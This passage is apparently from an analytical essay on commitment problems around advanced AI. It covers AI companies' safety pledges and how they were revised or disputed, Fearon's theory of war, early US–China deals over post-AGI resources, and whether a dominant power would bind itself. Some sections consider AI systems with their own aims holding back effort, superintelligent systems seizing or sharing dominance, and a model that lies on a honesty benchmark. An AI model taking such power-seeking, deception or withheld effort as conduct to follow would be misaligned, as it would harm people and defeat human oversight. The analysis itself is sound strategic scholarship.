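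The work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on the first tests and says the team's very limited capacity is limiting progress. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow and next steps for anyone who wants to help. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even after much explanation. If so, a model asked to choose between a binding demand and such an improvement may not understand what it would be giving up.

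### Developers' safety pledges

Most safety pledges by AI companies are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, presents voluntary pledges as a step towards an enforceable system. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American AI companies promised governments that they would publish and follow frameworks of this kind. But the text of the promise, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, allowed companies to change their approaches if they explained why in public updates.

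Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes four cases in which she thinks AI companies' safety pledges failed to bind them. She draws on the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks when companies change or violate their safety policies. In one case the company rewrote its pledge. The other three are disputes about whether a company followed its own rules.

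#### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

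Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. But anyone who decides whether the condition of their own commitment has been met would be tempted to find that it hasn't, especially if the commitment is burdensome to honour.

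Kaplan's objection arises because Anthropic's duty to pause depended on what its own model could do, not on whether its rivals would pause too. A promise to pause if the other leading companies did the same would have avoided his objection. But it would have required a way to check on the others, and a single company that refused could have released everyone else from the promise.

#### Disputes over what a pledge means

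A company that judges its own compliance may be able to escape a pledge without amending it. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in a model that carries out tasks on its own.

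In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher says that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

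The dispute with Google was about whether a model had changed enough to need new tests. Google had committed to evaluating updates that materially increased performance. The same month, it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. In all three cases, no independent body had the power to settle the dispute before release.

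#### How firmly the law binds developers

California's law SB 53 now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the developers write the frameworks themselves. Gallagher reports that Anthropic submitted a less detailed document under the law instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That document defined levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. As a result, only the vaguer commitments were legally enforceable, and the policy's detailed promises remained voluntary.

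The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. By Schelling's standard, a penalty that small commits a company to very little, although a public violation could also damage its reputation.

There is a case for keeping pledges easy to revise. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A company that had bound itself irrevocably to its first thresholds might now have to follow rules that nobody would choose. Gallagher objects to the companies' control over the revisions. She prefers the American system for financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

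#### What the pledges reveal about early binding

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate costly restraint. Gallagher's cases broadly support this prediction. When a commitment became expensive, these companies kept or recovered their freedom to act, which is evidence against the idea that AI developers are already hurrying to bind themselves.

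However, a safety pledge costs its maker money and mainly benefits other people, so the maker has an ongoing reason to look for a way out. A government or company that could gain at a rival's expense by binding itself would want a commitment that was hard to undo, and would gain nothing by including exceptions for itself.

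## Deals between rivals whose relative power is uncertain or shifting

A binding promise can prevent a war that both sides would rather avoid. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that because fighting destroys something, there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war, even if one side is much stronger. A good explanation of war between rational states must therefore show why they fail to settle. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have a motive to exaggerate. The second is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement that suits both of them today.

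### Why a rising power cannot promise moderation

Suppose two sides have a pie worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. One side is declining and would win a war with probability 0.8 now, but only 0.2 next year. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If the declining side attacks now, it expects 0.8 of two pies minus 0.1, which is 1.5. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pie this year. Next year the rising side could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will leave its rival no more than 0.3. The declining side therefore attacks, because peace is worth at most 1.3 to it.

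Suppose instead that the rising side could bind itself to leave its rival 0.8 this year and 0.75 next year. The declining side would get 1.55 instead of 1.5, and the rising side would get 0.45 instead of the 0.3 it expects from a war now. Both would gain, but next year the rising side would keep only 0.25 when it could expect 0.7 by fighting. Its rival knows that it will demand more then unless something forces it to keep its promise.

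The sides in this example understand each other perfectly and agree about who is stronger. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears being attacked later. In 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could destabilize Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to its word. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

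A shift in power has to be large and fast to have this effect. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that peace fails when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, that amount grows from 0.3 to 0.7, while peace saves only 0.2. If the declining side's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.5, the amount would have grown by just 0.1, and the rising side could have credibly offered enough to prevent war. It could also have done so if war had cost each side more than 0.2.

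A concession can also shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell explains that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance only slightly, but a concession that changes it abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can. A country asked to hand over its best AI model might face a similar problem.

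Rising powers can sometimes reassure others by giving up part of their new strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets this practice as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive to attack.

Advanced AI could shift power faster than ordinary economic growth does, but in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They think such a war would more likely be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That fits Fearon's argument, because a country with a monopoly has the most to lose when others catch up.

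### The case for dealing early

In the example, both sides know which of them is gaining power. If neither knows, each has a reason to share power as insurance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that such deals can only be made early, while that uncertainty remains, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it.

The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Without a deal, one of them becomes dominant and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1. Both have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. If each tenfold increase counts as 1, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

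If the United States has probability *p* of winning, its expected utility is 4*p*. A guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units would be worth exactly as much. China's equivalent is 10^(4(1−*p*)) units. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received its equivalent:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1−*p*))

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
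|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.9 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each side would value a guaranteed 5,000 units far more than the gamble. Both would accept an even split as long as the chance of an American victory is between about 8 and 92 percent. If that chance were 99 percent, the United States would insist on at least 91 percent of everything.

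The expected surplus shrinks as the sides learn more. Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will raise one side's chance to 0.9, with each side equally likely to benefit. Each side's expected chance remains 0.5, but the surplus falls from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side benefits. Delay also lowers the expected surplus when one side is already ahead. If *p* is 0.9 and will move to either 0.99 or 0.81 with equal probability, the expected surplus falls from 6,016 to about 4,568. This happens because the surplus is a concave function of *p*, so a move towards even odds adds less than an equal move away from them subtracts.

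When the surplus shrinks, the sides lose insurance against bad news about their bargaining position, though a later deal would still divide all 10,000 units. If *p* is 0.9 and the sides will split the surplus equally whenever they make a deal, the United States would get 6,989 units by dealing now. Waiting is worth about 7,488 guaranteed units to it, so it would rather wait. But waiting is worth only about 1,349 units to China, so both would prefer an immediate deal that gave the United States 8,000 and China 2,000 to waiting. Forethought also concludes, in general terms, that the leader has a reason to hold out but the weaker side can offer it enough to settle early.

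#### A veil of ignorance that is partly real

Early deals might also be fairer, because rivals who don't know which of them will win have a selfish reason to care about the loser. Once they know, bargaining power determines the terms. Forethought compares early deals to choices made behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi argued that if they maximized their own expected utility, they would choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's utility.

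This veil hides much less than the veil of ignorance philosophers imagine. American and Chinese leaders know which country they lead and what they value, even if they don't know who will win. So they have no reason to consider what they would want if they lived in Brazil or had not been born yet.

### Odds and attitudes to risk

Forethought's calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that rivals would. AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of them are imprecise. A country might not know that a rival had already broken into its systems. Both sides could therefore enter a war expecting to win.

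With logarithmic utility, two sides can reach a deal even if both are very overconfident. If each believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units, and the two demands still fit within 10,000. But this result depends on how strongly the sides dislike risk. The table shows the results when both sides have other utility functions.

| How utility rises with resources | Surplus at even odds | Highest chance of winning both sides can believe they have and still accept half |
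|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 92 percent |
| Square root | About 4,900 | 70 percent |
| In direct proportion | None | Just under 50 percent |

A government focused on its present citizens' safety and comfort may well be averse to risk on this scale, because a second galaxy's resources would do little for them. But a movement that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible, or an AI system with a similar goal, might value each additional star as much as the last. Two actors that did would gain nothing from insuring each other.

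If only one side is averse to risk, a deal is still possible, but it could be very unequal. At even odds, the side that does not mind risk would demand at least half, while its rival would accept as little as 100 units. Being willing to risk losing everything therefore strengthens a side's bargaining position, much as stubbornness does.

### Does the winner take everything?

The size of the surplus also depends on the loser being left with almost nothing, which Fearon disputes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, in an operation it could not test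 beforehand. The rival could add decoys, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

If the loser could keep 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, each side would value an even-odds gamble as much as 3,000 guaranteed units. The surplus from a deal would then be 4,000 units instead of 9,800. A deal would still be worthwhile, but the two sides would have less reason to hurry into one.

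Fearon's argument is strongest for a country's territory and vital interests. Nuclear weapons might not protect a claim to resources in space, because a threat to destroy a rival's cities over a distant star would be hard to believe. Beliefs matter as much as military facts. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that a country may attack because it fears losing its deterrent, even if that fear is technically unfounded.

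### Keeping the bargain once the odds are known

Fearon's argument about rising powers is a serious problem for Forethought's. Two countries may sincerely agree to share power while they are evenly matched, but whichever pulls ahead will have a reason to break the agreement. Forethought recognizes this and is only tentatively hopeful that the parties could enforce a deal.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. A penalty that seems large today, such as a damaged reputation, may matter little to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Even an honest promise may not last, because governments change and power may change the people who hold it. Making a large sacrifice in advance would prove little, since an aggressive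 government would make it too, to avoid being attacked before it became dominant. A deposit that the country would lose by breaking its word would be more convincing, but it would have to outweigh everything the country could gain from dominance.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can reassure a rival when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest agree that reassurance is very hard if a rival is certain that the United States will become dominant and would abuse its position. But a rival may doubt that AI can make any country dominant, that the United States will achieve dominance first, or that the United States would want to crush others. If the rival considers each of these 50 percent likely and independent, it sees a one in eight chance of being crushed. Modest reassurance might then be enough to dissuade it from starting a war.

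To estimate roughly how much trust a deal needs, suppose a country gives up its chance of winning in return for half of the 10,000 units, and will be left with 1 unit if its rival cheats. With logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning, it should sign if it is more than 54 percent sure that the deal will hold. If its chance of winning is 90 percent, it needs to be more than 97 percent sure. A deal is therefore easiest for both sides to accept before either has a clear lead.

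Besides enforcement by AI systems, Forethought suggests that the two countries could grow in step and punish each other's small violations as they occur. For this to work, each must be able to see what the other is doing, care enough about future cooperation, and be unable to win with a single violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty used a similar idea, limiting defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers remained vulnerable to retaliation.

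Repeated dealings don't help keep a deal in place if the first betrayal is fatal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Both would prefer living in peace to a gunfight, but neither can plan to punish a betrayal that kills him. If AI makes the winner dominant, the countries would be in a similar position, and the loser would find its insurance hardest to collect when it is most valuable.

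The countries would therefore have to sign early and also put the means of enforcement in place while each could still refuse to proceed without them. If they left enforcement until later, whichever country was ahead by then would have little reason to cooperate.

#### Sharing one AI instead of dividing the future

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) summarized the argument on a discussion forum, where readers proposed alternatives. One reader, OscarD, preferred that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together and that each have some influence over its decisions. He worried that two permanent camps would threaten each other, fight, or waste resources in a race to claim them. The countries might agree more readily if each thought its own tradition was the one an AI would judge right after reflecting on both. A joint system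 could also enforce the agreement, but an error in its design would affect everyone. Another reader, Michael Dickens, thought that countries able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus that they could do so safely.

### People outside the deal

Forethought presents early deals as voluntary agreements that benefit the parties and hurt nobody else. That is plausible for a small bet between two people, but much less plausible for a treaty that divides the resources of space between two governments. Most people live in neither country, and many citizens of each oppose their government's aims. People born later would inherit a division they had no say in.

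Whether the deal harms these people depends on what would have happened without it. If one country would otherwise have taken everything, two centres of power may be better for outsiders. They might be able to move from one system to the other, and the two could trade or learn from each other. But if Fearon is right that AI won't make anyone dominant, other countries might have kept a substantial share, and the treaty would take it from them.

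At even odds, each power needs only slightly more than 100 units to prefer a deal to the gamble, so nearly 9,800 units could go to the rest of humanity. Forethought notes that the parties could spend the surplus on moral public goods, things that many people value for ethical reasons. But the formula shows only that these uses are possible. Outsiders with nothing to offer or withhold would have to rely on the two governments' goodwill, or win a place in the negotiations.

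### Deciding before the parties are wise enough

The main objection Forethought considers is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake. It is different if they later realize they bought the insurance for poor reasons. Societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, because children may not appreciate what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

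Governments could make a similar mistake about the future. The surplus in Forethought's example is large because both sides see little value in having more once they have a lot. A government with that attitude might accept 100 units out of 10,000, and its successors might later discover important uses for the other 9,900. Reflection might therefore change the attitude to risk that makes an early deal attractive.

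Forethought proposes safeguards such as limits on how much anyone can sign away and rules for cancelling ill-judged deals. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Forethought and finm, goes further and suggests that the parties could agree now on general principles of exchange and let wiser people or AI systems work out the terms later. He suspects that truly wise deals would look quite different from any that Forethought describes. Vague principles would leave more room for reflection, but also more room for whichever side became stronger to interpret them in its own favour.

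Waiting is also risky, because one power might become dominant in the meantime and impose its unexamined values on everyone. An early agreement is therefore easier to justify for each side's share of power than for how each side uses it. Two governments that have settled only their shares can still change their minds about how to use them. Forethought suggests that early deals could cover only ownership.

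## Whether a dominant power would need to bind itself

A dominant power is a state, company, coalition or AI system that no rival can resist. It seems to have little use for commitments. In the division game it could take 80 of the 100 units, or all of them, whatever B did. Binding itself would gain it nothing and lose it option value. On this simple view, a commitment race ends when somebody wins, and the winner can then decide without hurry.

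A power with no rivals to deter may still have reasons to bind itself. It may want to guard against its own later decisions, or to win the trust of people whose work it needs. It may have had to make promises to allies while it was gaining power, and it may not expect to stay dominant forever.

### Its own later decisions

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can need to bind itself even if, unlike Ulysses, it never changes its aims. They assumed that everyone agrees on those aims and that the government knows exactly what its policies will do.

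One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses stand on it, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. If the government could bind itself never to build levees there, nobody would move in. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

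Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment is

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x)

where u* is its natural rate, xᵉ is the inflation people expect, x is actual inflation and λ is a positive constant. Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment. Suppose λ is 1, the natural rate is 5 percent, and the government thinks a little more inflation worth the jobs it would create until inflation reaches 4 percent. People work this out and expect 4 percent. Nobody is surprised, so unemployment stays at 5 percent and the country has 4 percent inflation for nothing. A government that had no power to raise inflation would have had the same unemployment with stable prices.

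This government weighs all the future effects of each decision, but it still runs into trouble because people have already acted on their guess about what it will do. The problem doesn't depend on greed or conflict. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households.

A monopolist can have a similar problem with its own future prices. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that the only seller of a durable good loses its monopoly power if it cannot commit to keeping the price high. Suppose ten buyers would each pay 100 units for a plot of land and another ten would pay 40. The seller would do best to charge 100 and sell ten plots, for a total of 1,000. But after selling those, it would gain by offering more plots at 40. The first ten buyers know this, so they wait for the lower price if they don't much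 mind the delay. The seller ends up selling 20 plots at about 40, for a total of 800, even though it has no rival. One way to avoid this is to lease the land instead of selling it.

A dominant power could run into Coase's problem if it sold permanent rights to resources in space. It could often solve such commitment problems by force, for instance by ordering people to pay 100 or keeping them off the flood plain. Force works less well on inventors, because people can't produce ideas on command. A dominant AI system might not need a commitment device. If it were updateless, it would keep to its original policy and leave the flood plain undefended, but this would deter settlers only if they knew it before they built.

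Human governments also have successors who may not share their aims. MacAskill observes in his essay for Forethought that leaving values open can seem reckless to those who hold them. Liberal democrats would fear a later fascist takeover, and fascists would fear liberal democracy. Very long lives would weaken this motive for binding, since a ruler who never dies needs no successor. He might then worry about what he will believe in a thousand years. As with Verbeek's Ulysses, binding himself against such a change would make sense only if he had reason to expect his judgment to get worse.

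### People whose work it needs

Suppose a subject can invest 50 units to produce 200. If the ruler is free to take everything afterwards, the subject invests nothing and the ruler gets nothing. If the ruler is bound to take only half, the subject invests and ends up with 100 units instead of 50, and the ruler gets the other 100, so both are better off when the ruler's power is limited.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) finds this pattern in seventeenth-century England. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest at the end of the year but refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years and did not get their money back until 1628. The Crown could raise such loans only by threatening the lenders.

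In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and it could no longer dismiss judges who displeased it. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40 percent of national income. The government paid 14 percent interest on a long-term loan in 1693 but only 3 percent on one in 1731.

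The new limits on the Crown may not explain all of this. Woodruff (2010) cites the political scientist David Stasavage's objection that stopping a king from repudiating his debts does not ensure that he can raise the taxes to pay them. North and Weingast themselves treat Parliament's agreement to provide enough tax revenue as part of the settlement. William was also far from dominant. He was fighting France and needed money, and Parliament's supporters had just shown that they could remove a king. His case is good evidence that a ruler can gain by accepting limits when others are strong enough to enforce them.

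A dominant power would need limits even if its intentions were good. Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue in *The Credible Executive* that a public-spirited leader cannot easily prove their motives, because an ill-motivated leader can make the same statements. Voters who cannot tell the two apart may deny both the freedom to act that they would give to the public-spirited one.

#### If AI does the work

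A ruler can stop needing cooperation. North and Weingast note that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts, but that several repudiated them after finding a more plentiful source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France confiscated the wealth of the Templars in similar circumstances.

AI labour could be such a source. If a ruler's own AI systems produce most of what it wants, the 100 units it could gain by reassuring a subject matter much less. They may not be worth the danger, either. Myerson (2008), in *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization*, models a ruler for whom political liberalization attracts investment and raises revenue, but also increases the risk of losing power. Suppose the ruler has a secure income of X units from elsewhere, and that accepting limits would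 add 100 units but create a probability *q* of overthrow, which would leave it with nothing. Accepting them pays only if

*q* < 100 / (X + 100)

A ruler with 100 units of other income should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, but one with 900 units should accept at most 10 percent. As AI makes a ruler richer, the ruler has less reason to bind itself for the sake of human investment.

A dominant power might still have some reason to bind itself. It may want honest information, original ideas or willing consent, which are hard to extract by force. And if its AI workers have aims of their own and can hold back effort, it will need to make credible promises to them.

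### Partners on the way to dominance

An actor needs help to become dominant. Engineers, investors, chip suppliers and allied governments might all help it win an AI race in return for a share of the benefits, but it no longer needs them once it has won.

Myerson (2008) analyses this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. In his numerical example, a ruler collects 90 units a year from an island and faces a challenger every five years on average. Each battle costs a captain who fights for the ruler 5 units, and the side with more captains is more likely to win. When leaders compete for power on the terms that suit them best, each recruits 30 captains and promises each of them 2.5 units a year, for a total of 75 of the 90 units.

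After a victory, the ruler is tempted to break this promise. If future income loses 5 percent of its value per year of delay, keeping his word is worth 100 units to him, while keeping all the revenue until the next challenger defeats him is worth 360. The captains foresee this, so they won't fight for him unless they have some way to hold him to it. Myerson's solution is a court where the captains meet, hear how the ruler has treated each of them, and can depose him if he cheats any of them. A leader facing rivals of this strength can raise an army if he accepts such a court, but otherwise cannot recruit a single captain.

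A court that can only abandon the ruler is much weaker. It can never secure its members more than a fraction

*p*λ / (δ + λ)

of the revenue, where *p* is the ruler's chance of winning a battle, λ is now the average number of challenges per year, and δ is the annual rate at which future income loses value. With even odds and a challenge every five years, the limit is 40 percent. If a challenge comes only once a century, it is about 8 percent, and if none ever comes, it is zero. Allies whose only threat is to withdraw their support therefore lose their hold on a leader at the moment he becomes dominant.

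Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state and so strengthen potential challengers. A leader can therefore make his promises last only by remaining less than fully dominant. Partners of an AI company or government would need to secure some independent control over its computers, weapons or money before it became dominant, and keep that control afterwards.

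Myerson acknowledges that Ivan the Terrible and Stalin abused their own courtiers, but he regards such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged what their leader would do. If supporters can misjudge a leader they know personally, an AI developer's partners may find it at least as hard to predict how the developer will behave with powers that nobody has held before.

### Fear of decline

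A dominant power may accept limits so that it keeps some of its advantages after it weakens. According to *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), the winner of a major war can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept. To build such an order, the winner joins institutions that restrain its own power, and the other states bind themselves to the same rules.

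Suppose a leading state and its weaker partners divide 100 units in each of two periods, and the leader expects to be much weaker in the second. Without an agreement, resistance wastes 10 units in each period.

| | Leader now | Partners now | Leader later | Partners later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 80 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| **Binding institutions** | 65 | 35 | 50 | 50 |

The institutions raise the leader's total from 110 to 115 and its partners' total from 70 to 85. But in the second period the partners would get 60 by leaving and 50 by staying. The leader gains only if they cannot leave, so it accepts limits on itself in exchange for binding them.

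Ikenberry argues that the wider the gap in power, the better placed the leader is to strike this bargain and the more the weaker states want it. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves more firmly than other states. His main case is the United States, which led the creation of the Bretton Woods economic institutions, the United Nations and NATO between 1944 and 1951. Relations among the Western democracies and Japan stayed stable even after the Soviet Union, their common enemy, collapsed.

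Ikenberry's critics doubt that these institutions did much to bind the leading state. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that the institutions effectively limit that state's power. The American Prospect (2011) lists occasions on which the United States ignored its partners or its own institutions, such as when it unilaterally abandoned the Bretton Woods exchange rates in the early 1970s and when it bombed Kosovo without UN approval. Ikenberry grants that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as it could.

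American strength could also explain the stability he describes. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, relays the political scientist Nuno Monteiro's point that other states may have declined to form a coalition against the United States because it was too strong, whatever its rules. Glaser (2019) also objects that the idea of a liberal international order covers only relations among its members. For the order's first four decades, the United States had a powerful rival outside it and needed allies against that rival. The American case is therefore weak evidence of what a power with no rivals anywhere would do.

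Fear of decline would also fade if AI made dominance permanent. Earlier leading states expected others to catch up because technology and economic growth had always shifted power. A power that controlled all advanced AI might expect to prevent such a shift. It would have Ikenberry's reason to bind itself only as long as it doubted that its dominance would last.

### Whether a sovereign can bind itself

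A dominant power may be unable to bind itself even if it wants to. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can be bound to himself alone, because whoever can bind himself can also release himself. No higher authority exists to enforce a sovereign's promises to its subjects. In *The Uneasy Case for the Flat Tax*, Buckley and Rasmusen (2000) ask what stops the sovereign from turning on its subjects once they have laid down their arms.

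The economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar argument in 2003 to explain why societies keep harmful policies. If contracts with rulers were enforceable, people could pay their rulers to adopt better policies, and everyone would gain. But rulers control enforcement, so they cannot commit to keeping such a contract. The people also cannot credibly promise to keep paying a ruler who has given up power.

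England after 1688 and Myerson's court suggest that a ruler's own supporters can enforce his promises if they can act together to remove him. This is only a partial answer to Hobbes, because it works only when the ruler depends on those supporters. A power that needed nobody's support would still be unable to bind itself, as Hobbes describes.

An AI-enforced constitution could bind even the ruler that set it up, because the ruler could not release itself by changing its mind. Hobbes might reply that the AI has become the sovereign, and ask who binds the AI. The AI's own goals would have to bind it. A human guard may enforce the rules from fear or for pay, and so needs watching. An AI whose goal was to uphold the constitution would not need a further enforcer, provided its builders had really given it that goal and the goal never changed.

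The subjects would also have to trust the enforcer, though not completely. In the investment example, a subject who is promised half of the 200 units should invest the 50 if the promise is more than 50 percent likely to hold. If the ruler binds itself to leave 150 units instead, the chance only has to be above one in three. A ruler can therefore make up for an enforcer that subjects only partly trust by promising them more.

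AI could make it possible to bind a ruler at about the same time as AI labour removes one of the main reasons a ruler would agree to be bound. People who want binding guarantees would be wise to demand them while the ruler still needs their work.

### Lasting without being bound

A dominant power can keep its values forever without making any commitment. Forethought counts this among the central cases of lock-in, where the people in charge could change society but never do. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained an AI to imitate him, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later ruler might design new citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. Nobody in such a society would want to reform it, even though no rule would prevent the ruler from doing so.

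A ruler's refusal to bind itself is therefore weak evidence that the future remains open. Somebody might still persuade an unbound ruler to change course, which a binding commitment would prevent, but the value of that possibility depends on whether the chance of persuasion lasts. If a ruler has a 1 percent chance of changing course in each century, it has a 90 percent chance of staying the same for a thousand years, but it will almost certainly change within a million. If the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every century, because the ruler gets better at avoiding unwelcome arguments, there is a 98 percent chance that it will never change, which makes it nearly as fixed as a bound ruler.

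### One power or several

A single dominant power is in some ways well placed to reflect. With no rival to forestall, it can postpone large decisions, and it can reverse its mistakes without anyone else's permission. But it may not use this freedom. Forethought argues that moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against opponents, which a dictator never has to do. The people most likely to seize such power may also be unusually narcissistic or cruel.

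The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the risks of one superintelligent AI system dominating with the risks of several sharing power. Suppose each system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But the systems might fight long wars with human casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several powers would be safer.

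Their comparison is most persuasive if the systems' values vary independently. If each of ten such systems had a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one did would be 65 percent. If developers trained all ten by the same flawed method, that chance might be little better than 10 percent. Even a friendly minority would have to bargain with the rest, and might get little if the others were stubborn.

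It may be that nobody gets to choose whether there is one power or several. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first system prevails if it can complete an attack before the second has caught up and prepared a defence. If an attack takes 6 days and the second system is 60 days behind, only the first survives. If an attack takes 30 days, and the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, both survive.

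If there were several powers, they would still have motives to bind themselves that a single power lacks, including the temptation to commit first. They might also reach a stable division of territory without a treaty. Forethought notes that if defence becomes much easier than attack, the first allocation of star systems could last indefinitely, because no power could conquer another.

Whether several powers leave more room for revision than one depends largely on whether each can change course alone. Suppose reflection reveals a serious moral error, and each power independently has a 50 percent chance of being willing to correct it. A single dominant power would correct it half the time. Five powers that had bound themselves to a treaty that required unanimity to amend would correct it about 3 percent of the time. If each of the five could correct the error in its own territory, at least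 one would do so about 97 percent of the time, and the others could then see how the change worked out.

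## The record of political commitments meant to be permanent

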